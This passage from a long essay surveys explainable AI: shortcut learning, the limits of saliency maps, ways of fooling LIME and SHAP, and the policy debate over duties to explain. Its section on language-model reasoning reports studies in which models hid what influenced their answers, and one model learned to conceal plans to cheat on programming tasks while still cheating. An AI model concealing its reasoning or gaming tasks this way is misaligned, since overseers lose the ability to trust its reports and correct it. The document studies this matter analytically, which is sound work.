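The asthma pattern would have failed as soon as a hospital acted on it. Other models have relied on cues that disappear when the model is used somewhere new. Researchers call these models "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse in early-1900s Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer, because the horse was reading the questioner's posture.

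Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, described an image classifier that recognised horses almost perfectly. They used a form of feature attribution that colours a picture's pixels by importance, and it highlighted a copyright tag that appeared in many of the horse photographs. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds that the organisers and participants of the competition behind the dataset had overlooked the tags for years, and that explaining the classification of a single image could be enough to expose the fault.

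Medical researchers soon reported similar discoveries. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used explanation methods to show that systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease. The systems looked accurate but failed in new hospitals. In *Mask of Truth*, SHAP maps showed that a model for detecting enlarged hearts partly relied on pacemakers, which often accompany the condition but do not cause it.

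These cases were easy because a person can recognise a copyright tag or a pacemaker at a glance. *Mask of Truth* also reports maps that highlighted the edges of X-rays for no apparent reason, and notes that explanations of single images may miss shortcuts spread across the whole image, such as the noise of a particular scanner. Even a clear map can be ambiguous. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that classifies a 20-year-old as a young adult, with the teeth highlighted. The viewer cannot tell whether the model used the whiteness of the teeth or the smile.

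Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case where nobody knows what to look for. They planted artificial cues in training images, confirmed that models relied on them, and applied three types of post-hoc explanation. The explanations did not reliably reveal cues that the user did not already know about, especially inconspicuous ones such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also pointed to cues that a model did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports more encouraging results for some methods. It scores a method by how well its explanations separate models that rely on a planted cue from models that do not. However, an investigator with one suspect model usually has no clean model to compare it with.

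An experiment casts doubt on the horse case itself. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs in one version of the data, on half of each in a second, and on none in a third. Models trained on the first version learned to use the watermark as a clue. Their AUC fell from 0.92 on similar images to 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Models trained on the second version showed no such fall.

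Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to every model, using the same test images with and without the watermark. If the methods revealed what a model had learned, they should have assigned far more importance to the watermark in the models that used it. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while its role in training explained at most 3%. The methods highlighted the watermark even for models trained on images without it. One of the five was the method used in the horse study, with the same settings.

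The horse classifier may still have relied on the tags, but a map that highlights them is weak evidence that it did. Changing the picture and checking how the output changes gives better evidence, and is close to what Pfungst did with the horse. *RoentMod* applies this idea to chest X-rays by adding a synthetic disease to a real, healthy scan and measuring how a model's predictions for several conditions change. If adding one disease raises the prediction for another, the model may be using a shortcut.

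### Fairness

A regulator checking whether a lender's model uses race might request feature attributions for a sample of refusals. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) showed how a dishonest lender could pass that check. LIME and SHAP explain a decision by altering the applicant's details many times and recording how the output changes. Many of the altered applicants are unlike any real person, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job, so a lender can train a second model to tell them apart from real ones. The system then decides by race when an applicant looks real and switches to a harmless rule, such as one that uses only income, when the applicant looks artificial. LIME and SHAP learn mostly from the artificial cases, so they attribute the decision to income.

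The paper demonstrated the trick on three real datasets. A later paper, *Unfooling perturbation-based post hoc explainers*, proposes a defence that uses an anomaly detector to look for outputs that are unusual given the inputs. A regulator could more simply compare actual refusals for applicants with similar finances. The trick leaves the real decisions as discriminatory as before, so this comparison would expose a lender that refuses everyone of one race.

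Attributions can also mislead when the lender is honest. If a model never receives an applicant's sex but penalises part-time work, sex cannot appear in the attributions, but women may still fare worse. The attributions can show the regulator that part-time work matters, but the regulator still has to find out who works part-time and whether the penalty reflects a real difference in repayment.

### Informativeness

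An explanation that would look the same for a completely different model gives a loan officer no information about the one in use. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used two tests to check whether a saliency map changes when the model does, as a useful map should. A saliency map is a feature attribution that shows which pixels in an image are important. In the first test, the researchers replaced a trained network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the map each time. In the second, they shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a network could learn them only by memorising, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

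Two of the methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, and in the first test their maps hardly changed however much of the network the researchers randomised. Integrated Gradients, another popular method, had a mixed result. Its values changed a great deal, and many changed sign, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people cannot judge such maps by eye.

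Newer methods have since failed the same check. Sparse autoencoders break a language model's internal activations into components, which another model then labels in words. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied them to language models with random weights. In many settings, the results scored about as well on the usual quality measures as those from trained models. A high score therefore does not show that researchers have found anything the model learned.

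Methods that do respond to the model may still contradict one another. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another.

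Krishna and colleagues defined several measures of disagreement. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Explanation methods can disagree even about a model that everyone understands, such as the lender's scorecard. Shapley values ranked the refused applicant's missed payments first (−95), debt second (−30) and income third (−10). A gradient method instead measures how much the score would move if one input changed slightly. One more missed payment would lower her score by 40 points, an extra thousand of income would raise it by 2, and an extra percentage point of debt would lower it by 1. This method therefore ranks income second and debt third. The two top-2 lists share only missed payments, so their feature agreement is 1/2.

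Neither ranking is wrong. Shapley values divide the whole gap between the applicant and the baseline, while the gradient describes the effect of a small change from where she is now. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes this point about many reported disagreements. It cites results in which the median rank correlation between supposedly interchangeable methods was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But it argues that a disagreement reveals a fault only when both methods are meant to measure the same quantity with the same baseline.

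This defends the methods better than it helps their users. Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies one explanation method to different types of model that make the same predictions, and finds that the attributions still differ. Two lenders could therefore refuse the same applicant and give her different reasons, both faithful to their models.

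### Warranted trust

An explanation that looks equally convincing whether the model is right or wrong can lead people to trust the system more than its accuracy justifies.

Suppose the lender's model is right about 80 of 100 applicants. A loan officer who sees only the scores overrules it 20 times, 10 times when it is right and 10 times when it is wrong, so she makes 80 correct decisions. The lender then adds explanations that make every score look well founded, and she overrules the model only 10 times, five times when it is right and five when it is wrong. She now follows the model in 90 cases instead of 80, but she still makes 80 correct decisions. To help her, the explanations would have to make her overrule the model less often when it is right without doing the same when it is wrong.

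An officer who doesn't know the correct answer can judge only whether an explanation seems plausible, which is a poor guide to whether it is faithful to the model. In the label-shuffling test of Adebayo and colleagues, networks that had learned nothing useful still produced maps that an analyst might have accepted as legitimate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, cited by Krishna and colleagues, found that supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. Even a faithful explanation can therefore fail to help, perhaps because its detail distracts the reader from an obvious error. Longo and colleagues treat it as widely accepted that explainability alone does not make a system trustworthy.

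### The written reasoning of language models

Language models make the problem of plausibility more acute because they write fluent reasons for almost anything. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

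Developers could try to fix this by training models to write better reasoning, but this can backfire. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model penalised for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks learned to leave out the plans and keep cheating. A developer could cause the same problem by accident if a penalty meant for a model's actions also applied to its written reasoning. Baker and colleagues advise developers against strongly rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

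Written reasoning can still be useful despite these results. A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, but it may have less choice about writing out its reasoning on harder tasks. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that when a model can't complete a task without working through it in text, the text has to contain much of the real computation. In their experiments, models struggled to hide such reasoning from a monitor unless they had substantial help.

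Reasoning of this kind is more useful for catching some misbehaviour than for justifying a decision. If the reasoning from a lender's model cites an applicant's nationality as grounds for refusing her, the compliance officer has good reason to investigate. If nationality never appears, the officer learns much less, particularly if the lender trained the model to produce reasoning that compliance officers approve of.

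### Krishnan's objection

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) questions whether people should pursue interpretability at all. Krishnan argues that the term has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination or having good grounds to believe an output. They can often achieve those goals in other ways, which they may overlook if they fixate on interpretability.

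Much of the evidence supports this. In the cat and dog experiment, changing the test images exposed the model's reliance on watermarks, which the attributions barely showed. Actual refusal rates would expose what the lender concealed in its LIME and SHAP explanations. Only a trial could show whether refinancing prevents defaults.

Philosophers have answered both parts of the argument. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021), in *What is Interpretability?*, define interpreting as turning one explanation into another that its audience understands better. This gives the word a clearer meaning but leaves open how often anyone needs to interpret. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people subject to institutional decisions need explanations to look after their own interests, including by planning around the rules and challenging mistakes. Krishnan's alternatives serve these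 purposes less well. A lender could send the refused applicant her file, but without an explanation she might not know that the two wrongly recorded payments were worth disputing.

The asthma case suggests another reply, that someone has to think of a direct test before running it, and the pneumonia researchers feared patterns that nobody had thought of. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing on outside data is not enough to ensure that a model relies on medically relevant signs. But Adebayo and colleagues found post-hoc explanations ineffective, too, when the cues were unknown. The reply is therefore a stronger argument for interpretable models, in which a doctor can inspect every term, than for explanations added to opaque models.

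### What practitioners use explanations for

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt et al., 2020), an early study of how organisations used explanations, drew on interviews with about fifty people at about thirty organisations. It found that engineers used most of the explanations to debug the models they had built, and that few explanations reached the people the models affected.

More recent interviews had different results, at least for systems that process language. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 specialists, most of them in industry, conducted between December 2023 and September 2024. The paper groups their answers by Adadi and Berrada's four reasons for wanting explanations. Thirteen specialists gave reasons involving justification, such as winning users' trust or complying with regulations.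 Five mentioned control, mainly debugging, one mentioned improvement, and nobody mentioned discovery. Explainability was a main requirement in the work of seven, optional for five, and not a consideration for three.

The difference from 2020 may reflect who took part as much as any change over time, since both groups were small and chosen in different ways. It still matters for judging the methods, because an engineer who uses a misleading attribution to look for a bug will probably discover the error when the fix doesn't work, while a client reassured by the same attribution may never discover it. Most of the specialists used SHAP or LIME, and 11 of the 15 said their current methods were not sufficient for their goals. They complained, among other things, that they had no agreed way to tell whether an explanation was good.

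Wider evidence on this point is limited. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies handle matters such as fairness, safety and explainability. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Researchers therefore know much more about what practitioners say they do with explanations than about what effects the explanations have.

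In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) watched eight practitioners at the vehicle maker Daimler Truck think aloud while writing explainability requirements for a driver-assistance feature that the company's staff already knew. The participants had different ideas of what an explanation was. In brainstorming sessions they drifted towards familiar properties such as performance and safety, and they were unsure how to make the explainability requirements measurable. When checking the finished requirements, they often discussed whether the wording was clear rather than whether the explanations would help anyone understand the system or make a decision.

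## The view that demands for explanation hold back useful AI

If explanations often fail to do what people want from them, requiring them could keep good AI systems out of use for little benefit. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank in Washington, made this argument in two papers in spring 2018, shortly before the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. *The Impact of the EU's New Data Protection Regulation on AI* (Wallace and Castro, 2018) predicted that the regulation would put European companies at a disadvantage and sometimes harm the consumers it was supposed to protect. *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability* (New and Castro, 2018) urged the United States not to follow the EU's example, arguing that "a mandate for algorithmic explainability is essentially a mandate to use less-effective AI".

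Others agreed. The Niskanen Center described New and Castro's case as similar to one that Curt Levey and Ryan Hagemann had made in *The Wall Street Journal*. Data Science Central's *Why I agree with Geoff Hinton* defended the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had dismissed the need for explainable AI. In a 2020 Twitter post, Hinton asked readers to imagine having cancer and choosing between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but cannot explain how it works and a human surgeon who can explain but cures 80%. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

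New and Castro object to general duties to explain but accept narrower ones. They think explanation can help with tools that inform criminal sentencing, for example, because a court loses little when such a tool unfairly harms a defendant, and so has little incentive to fix it. The Center for Data Innovation (2019) later wrote that opacity is a drawback only when a particular decision requires explanation. The dispute is therefore mostly about how many decisions require explanation, and how much harm a duty does when it also covers the others. A duty could slow adoption in at least four ways, and each would need a different remedy.

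### Excluding the most accurate model

Suppose the lender's neural network would misjudge 150 of every 1,000 applicants and its scorecard 180. If only the scorecard can satisfy a duty to explain, the duty causes 30 extra mistakes per 1,000 applicants. Wallace and Castro consider this unfair as well as inefficient, since it means refusing loans to some people who would have repaid. New and Castro add that when no simpler model is good enough, the duty amounts to a ban. Their example is self-driving cars, where recognising pedestrians even slightly less accurately could be very dangerous.

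*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) restates the argument mathematically. Let κ(δ) be the complexity of the simplest explanation that matches a model to within an error of δ. If a regulator demands an explanation with an error below δ but sets a complexity limit below κ(δ), nobody can comply.

This can happen even with the lender's scorecard. Suppose a regulator wants every score explained by separate points for income, missed payments and debt, with an error of no more than 5 points for any applicant. No such explanation exists, because the 30-point joint penalty depends on both missed payments and debt. However the lender divides it into separate points, the explanation will be wrong by at least 7.5 points for some applicant. Adding a fourth term for the combination would remove the error, so the regulator has to accept either a longer explanation or a less accurate one.

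The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it concerns explanations of a whole model. A duty to give reasons for a single refusal is much easier to meet. The lender can tell the applicant that she would have passed with one missed payment instead of three, which is short and exactly true. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) similarly concludes that AI systems are not indecipherable if one asks for the kind of explanation the law normally uses.

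This mechanism also depends on explainable systems being less accurate than systems that are harder to explain. New and Castro expect such a gap in the short term but say research might close it. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

### Cost and delay

A legal requirement can make an AI system more expensive without banning it. Wallace and Castro's main example is the GDPR right to have a person review a fully automated decision with serious effects, such as a loan refusal. The EU's advisory group on data protection said the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Wallace and Castro call this "essentially a tax" on systems whose calculations a person could not practically repeat.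 They expected companies to respond by using simpler models or giving up on AI.

The size of the tax depends on details they do not estimate. If the lender refuses 10,000 applicants a year and 5% of them ask for a review, it must do 500 reviews. At half an hour each, these take 250 hours of staff time. If each takes a data scientist a full day, they take 500 working days, more than two full-time employees could work in a year. A large bank could afford either, but the second might stop a new company from launching.

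Human review is also a separate duty from explanation. Wallace and Castro list nine features of the GDPR that affect AI, including limits on reusing data and a right to have data erased, and only one of the nine is the right to explanation. Even if their forecast about the regulation as a whole were correct, the right to explanation might cause little of the damage.

New and Castro argue that new duties to explain decisions are redundant where the law already requires reasons, as it does when a US bank refuses a loan. This weakens their point about cost, at least for banks, which must already give reasons whether a person or a model makes the decision. The extra cost would fall mainly on organisations that have never had to do so.

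Requiring explanations is harder to defend if they do no good. Babic and Cohen, in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that the law should require explainability only if it meets certain conditions, which current methods often fail to meet. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* is more optimistic, arguing that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI systems more accurate together and help doctors justify their decisions.

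### Gaming and trade secrets

New and Castro worry that companies will invest less in software if competitors can copy it. They also worry that people will game algorithms whose workings are disclosed. In their account, website owners knew which keywords an early version of Google's search engine rewarded, and they filled their pages with hidden text to rise in the rankings. Google now combines hundreds of factors, and New and Castro think that disclosing them would bring the problem back.

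These objections mostly concern publishing code, which New and Castro themselves distinguish from explaining a decision. An applicant who is refused a loan and learns that one missed payment would have been acceptable cannot rebuild the lender's scorecard from that one fact. But a competitor who collected enough of these explanations could probably work out the scorecard's weights, because a scorecard has few weights. A complicated model would be harder to copy this way.

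New and Castro also argue that disclosing algorithms would not help regulators much, because expert programmers disagreed publicly about what part of Reddit's ranking algorithm did after the website disclosed it. This argument may weaken the concern about gaming, since people who want to game an algorithm may struggle to understand published code if experts cannot. The concern about trade secrets remains, because a competitor can copy code without understanding it.

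### Uncertainty about the rule

A company may also hold back from using AI because it cannot tell what counts as an explanation. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Wallace and Castro point out that this could mean a general description of the system or a precise account of one decision. The advisory group said that companies would "not necessarily" have to disclose the full algorithm, which left open the possibility that they sometimes would. A non-binding introductory passage of the regulation mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached. Goodman and Flaxman, in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, thought the law might create such a right in practice, and saw it as an opportunity as well as a challenge for industry.

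Wallace and Castro expected many companies to follow the strictest reading because the penalties were so large. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, so a lender with a turnover of €50 million could be fined 40% of it. Companies also had reason to doubt that a lenient reading would last, because the EU's highest court had already derived a "right to be forgotten" from an earlier data law that never mentioned one.

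The problem is worse if developers must explain a system before launching it. *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (2021) argues that developers can rarely give the kind of narrative account that law and regulation call for, so requiring one in advance will often amount to a ban. Insurers could have the same effect by refusing to cover systems that lack such an account.

However, uncertainty is a reason to make the rule clearer, and a clearer rule could still be demanding. Wallace and Castro wanted the EU to accept a basic description of how the algorithm works and what data it uses. A regulator could remove just as much uncertainty by requiring a detailed explanation of each decision, though this might rule out some models. Both papers also appeared before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, so their claims about how companies would respond are predictions.

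### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known medical case for this view in 2019. As *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) recounts, London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it works. In both cases, doctors relied on evidence that patients improved, and London thinks they should judge AI systems the same way.

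London also thinks that a plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients because they believed this would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that this theory was false. London therefore wants careful testing to come before explanation, and describes a blanket preference for simpler models as a "lethal prejudice" because less accurate diagnoses lead to deaths.

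*Building a house without foundations?*, an interview study of intensive care in 24 countries, quotes physicians who would use an unexplained system if they had evidence that it worked. One noted that anaesthetists already depend on monitors with patented algorithms they cannot inspect. Another expected people to be happy with a black box until it stopped working or somebody used it for a purpose its makers had not intended.

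Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, objects that a drug is a poor comparison. A doctor who cannot say how lithium works can still say why she chose it, for instance because it helped similar patients in trials. An AI system that makes a diagnosis takes over part of the doctor's reasoning, and nobody may be able to give its reasons. London could answer that the doctor still has the same kind of reason, since the system did better than doctors in a trial. That seems an adequate reason for adopting the system, but it is a weaker reason for accepting a particular diagnosis, because a trial shows the system's average benefit and not whether this patient is an exception.

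The Prindle Institute's *The Insufficiency of Black Box AI* describes a hypothetical case in which 99% of the people examined by a machine have tuberculosis. No reasonable doctor would diagnose someone with tuberculosis merely because the machine had examined them. A black box may have much better grounds for its diagnoses, but the doctor cannot see them and so cannot tell when they fail.

This objection can be tested on Hinton's example, in which the AI surgeon would fail to cure 10 out of 100 patients. Suppose the human surgeon would have cured six of those 10. If someone could identify the six in advance and send them to the human, the two surgeons would cure 96 patients between them. An explanation could be valuable if it helped to pick out the six, much as a readable model helped people find the problem with asthma patients. But a patient who cannot know whether she is one of the six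 still has a better chance of being cured by the AI surgeon. The objection gives hospitals a reason to look for explanations, and perhaps to keep testing different groups of patients, but it does not by itself justify banning the system until they have an explanation.

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* instead challenges London on outcomes. Doctors may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and a system that doctors ignore doesn't help their patients. In *Data over dialogue*, Hatherley (2025) applies London's phrase to the opposite preference, suggesting that favoring accurate black boxes could itself be a lethal prejudice. Whether it is depends on how doctors behave, which researchers cannot learn by testing the model alone.

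### Trust based on reliability

Durán and Jongsma offered a more general defence in 2021, based on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They argue that a doctor is justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose recommended by an AI system if the system is reliable, whether or not anyone can explain the recommendation.

Their standard for reliability, as Buijsman (2026) describes it, requires evidence of sound development methods and expert knowledge of the subject as well as a high score on a test set. A system built to detect criminality from photographs of faces might do well on a test but would still fail their standard, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality. This partly answers the worry about shortcuts such as copyright tags. However, the experts would have to know which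 input the system was using, and for an opaque model that may require some explanation.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot provide the trust people want from them. Suppose a second program explains the lender's neural network. The lender needs some reason to think that the second program describes the network correctly. If that takes a third program, the third needs checking too, and so on without end. Buijsman replied in 2023 that people can check some explanations without another explanation. To check the counterfactual that the applicant would have passed with one missed payment, the lender can enter one missed payment and see whether the model passes her. Durán and Jongsma's argument is stronger against explanations that a user cannot check so directly, such as a simple model that imitates a complicated one.

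In the later paper, Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, but denies that accurate systems guarantee good outcomes. In one experiment the paper cites, Schemmer and colleagues asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% after seeing advice from a system that was 86% accurate. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. In another, Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI assistance in evaluating job candidates. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

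These experiments show that an organisation should test the people and the system together, but not that explanations would have helped. Buijsman concedes that current explanations generally fail to produce the right amount of reliance, and proposes letting opaque systems support people who can explain the final decision without referring to the system's reasoning. Blackman reached a compatible conclusion in a 2025 review of the medical debate, finding a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability.

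### One standard for people and machines

Both papers from the Center for Data Innovation argue that demands for explanation hold algorithms to a stricter standard than people. New and Castro note that employers reject applicants because their names sound African American, yet nobody makes employers publish their reasons for every rejection. Wallace and Castro add, much as Norvig did, that people can be sincere but wrong about the reasons for their own decisions. If only algorithmic decisions must be explained, a company can avoid the requirement by giving the decisions back to people, who may be less accurate and more biased.

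Zerilli and colleagues developed the philosophical version of this argument in 2019. They reviewed evidence that human decisions are often opaque too, and argued that some proposed rules hold AI to a higher standard than is necessary or helpful. People justify what they do by referring to their beliefs and aims rather than their neurons, and Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithms should work at the same level. On this view, if a loan officer can normally justify a decision by saying "she has missed three payments", a lender that uses a neural network should not have to describe the network's calculations either.

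The argument has since spread to other settings. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) notes that scientific conclusions always carry some risk of error, even without AI, and argues that scientists do not need full transparency from AI to trust it. Warwick Business School suggests that people could trust an AI system as they trust one another, by seeing whether it behaves consistently, responds to challenges and corrects itself.

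Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defended the double standard, arguing that in some kinds of situation algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people. They applied this argument to automated transport. Buijsman (2026) mentions a mistake that suggests one reason they might be right. Tesla's driving software took the full moon for an orange traffic light, and cars slowed down on the motorway. People don't need to check whether a human driver would do this, because they have a good idea of the mistakes other people make. They have much less experience of the mistakes a neural network makes, so its designers may need to look inside it to anticipate them.

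New and Castro themselves point to scale as another reason. A biased loan officer can mistreat only the few applicants she sees each week, while a flawed algorithm can misjudge hundreds across a bank. An expensive investigation is therefore easier to justify for one algorithm than for every loan officer. Still, this is mainly a reason for regulators to examine the system as a whole, which might involve testing it more than explaining it.

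The Center for Data Innovation wants the rules to depend on how serious a decision is, regardless of whether a person or a machine makes it. Such rules would not necessarily mean fewer explanations. They could extend duties to explain decisions, like those of US lenders, to more human decisions, and then a company would gain nothing by replacing its algorithm with a person.

### Robbins's catch

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, agrees that the need for explanation should depend on the decision. People do not have to explain everything they do, only the actions that seriously affect others. Requiring all AI to be explainable would therefore sacrifice the benefits of low-risk systems for no good reason. Robbins doubts that principles of explainability are meant to cover every system, but thinks their wording leaves it unclear which ones are exempt.

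When a decision does need explaining, the explanation is useful only if someone can tell whether the reasons in it are acceptable. Robbins argues that anyone who already knows the acceptable reasons could write them into an ordinary program, as the lender did with its scorecard, and would not need machine learning.

Buijsman (2023) rejects this step. People can recognise a cat, and can tell whether someone else has recognised one for the right reasons, without being able to write down rules that define a cat. Similarly, the lender's analysts may know that missed payments are an acceptable reason for refusal and that race is not, but not know how many points to deduct for a missed payment. A model can learn that from past loans, and the analysts can then check which inputs it uses.

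Robbins's paper also supports the Center for Data Innovation's position less than its title suggests. Robbins gives the refusal of a loan as an example of a decision that requires an explanation, and concludes that machine learning should not make such decisions. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, is less strict, treating explainability as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a weightier consideration overrides it. On that view, a large enough gain in accuracy could justify an opaque lending model, but the lender would have to make the case for it.

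### What has to be true

A duty to explain holds back a useful AI system only if three conditions are met. The system must work better in actual use than the best explainable alternative, after allowing for how people respond to its advice. The duty must be what stops the launch, rather than the organisation's own caution. And there must be no affordable explanation that satisfies the rule, since otherwise the organisation could comply and launch.

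The organisation must also be able to show by testing that the system is reliable, including in unusual cases and after conditions change. This is easiest when the correct answer soon becomes known. Wallace and Castro give the example of a doctor who can check a skin cancer diagnosis with a biopsy. A lender must wait years to learn whether its borrowers repay, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

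That last gap also matters for New and Castro's claim that market forces will correct most bad algorithms. They say a bank has every reason to avoid mistakes, because it loses money both when it lends to someone who defaults and when it turns away someone who would have repaid. But only the defaults show up in its accounts. If the model wrongly refuses a group of good borrowers, the bank sees no evidence of the error, and the borrowers may have no way to point it out unless they receive reasons they can dispute.

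## The view that opacity holds AI back and explanations speed it up

An organisation may leave a useful AI system idle, even when the law allows it, because the people who would work with it don't understand it well enough to rely on it. If so, better explanations would increase the use of AI. In May 2017, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began funding a four-year programme on explainable AI, based on a version of this idea.

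### What DARPA wanted

In *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, David Gunning, who managed the programme, and Aha describe its goal as AI that users can understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage. By users they mean the people who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst who has to decide which recommendations to pursue when many are false alarms. Another example is an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on missions, reviews an explanation of its behaviour afterwards, and decides which tasks to give it next.

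Appropriate trust can mean less use, but knowing a system's limits can also lead an organization to adopt it in part rather than reject it. Suppose the lender's neural network misjudges 150 of every 1,000 applicants and its loan officers misjudge 140. The lender has no reason to switch. Now suppose that 80 of the network's mistakes fall among the 200 self-employed applicants, where the officers make only 28. If explanations revealed this, the lender could use the network for the other 800 applicants and leave the self-employed to the officers, which would reduce the mistakes to 98. The lender could also find the pattern by comparing error rates by type of work, but someone would have to think of doing so.

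DARPA shared some of the worries of people who oppose duties to explain. Gunning and Aha thought that the most accurate methods were often the least explainable. The agency funded research that might ease this conflict between accuracy and explainability. Some teams modified neural networks to learn features that people could recognise, some tried to build better interpretable models, and others developed ways to approximate any black box with a model that people could understand.

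Under the evaluation plan, users would work with an explainable system with its explanations on, the same system with them off, and a leading system that offered no explanations. Suppose loan officers decide 76% of cases correctly with the explainable system when its explanations are off, 79% when they are on, and 80% with the leading system. The explanations help, but the lender would still do slightly better with the leading system, a difference that would not show up in a study without that system.

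### The barrier claim

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues applied the idea to AI in general, calling explainability one of the main barriers to its practical use. They say that people are reluctant to adopt techniques that are not directly interpretable, tractable and trustworthy, but they cite earlier work for this and do not measure adoption themselves.

They say interpretability could make a model easier to put into practice by helping developers detect bias in the training data, notice small changes to an input that would flip a prediction, and check that only meaningful variables affect the output. These benefits concern the quality of the model, so they could matter even in an organisation whose staff would happily use a black box.

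### Amodei's essay and what followed

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wrote that AI systems are "simply not used in many applications", such as high-stakes finance and safety-critical work, because they are opaque. One reason he gave was that developers cannot fully set limits on what the models will do, and a few mistakes could be very harmful. The other was that the law sometimes requires decisions to be explainable, as in mortgage assessment.

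The two reasons call for different kinds of explanation. Developers who want to limit a model's mistakes need to know what it might do in cases they have not tested, but they don't have to show this work to the mortgage applicant. To comply with the law, the lender needs reasons it can give her. The mortgage example also supports the opposing view, because repealing the requirement would remove the obstacle too. Amodei gives no figures on how many uses are closed to opaque models, or on how opacity compares with obstacles such as cost.

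Amodei also acknowledged a commercial interest in the claim. He said Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain an advantage over its competitors, especially in industries that value explanations highly. Its goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

Amodei's later essays give more weight to safety. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) compares a model to a clockwork watch that keeps good time but has a worn part, which only someone who opens the case will notice. By then Anthropic was using interpretability to audit new models for signs of deception before release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it.

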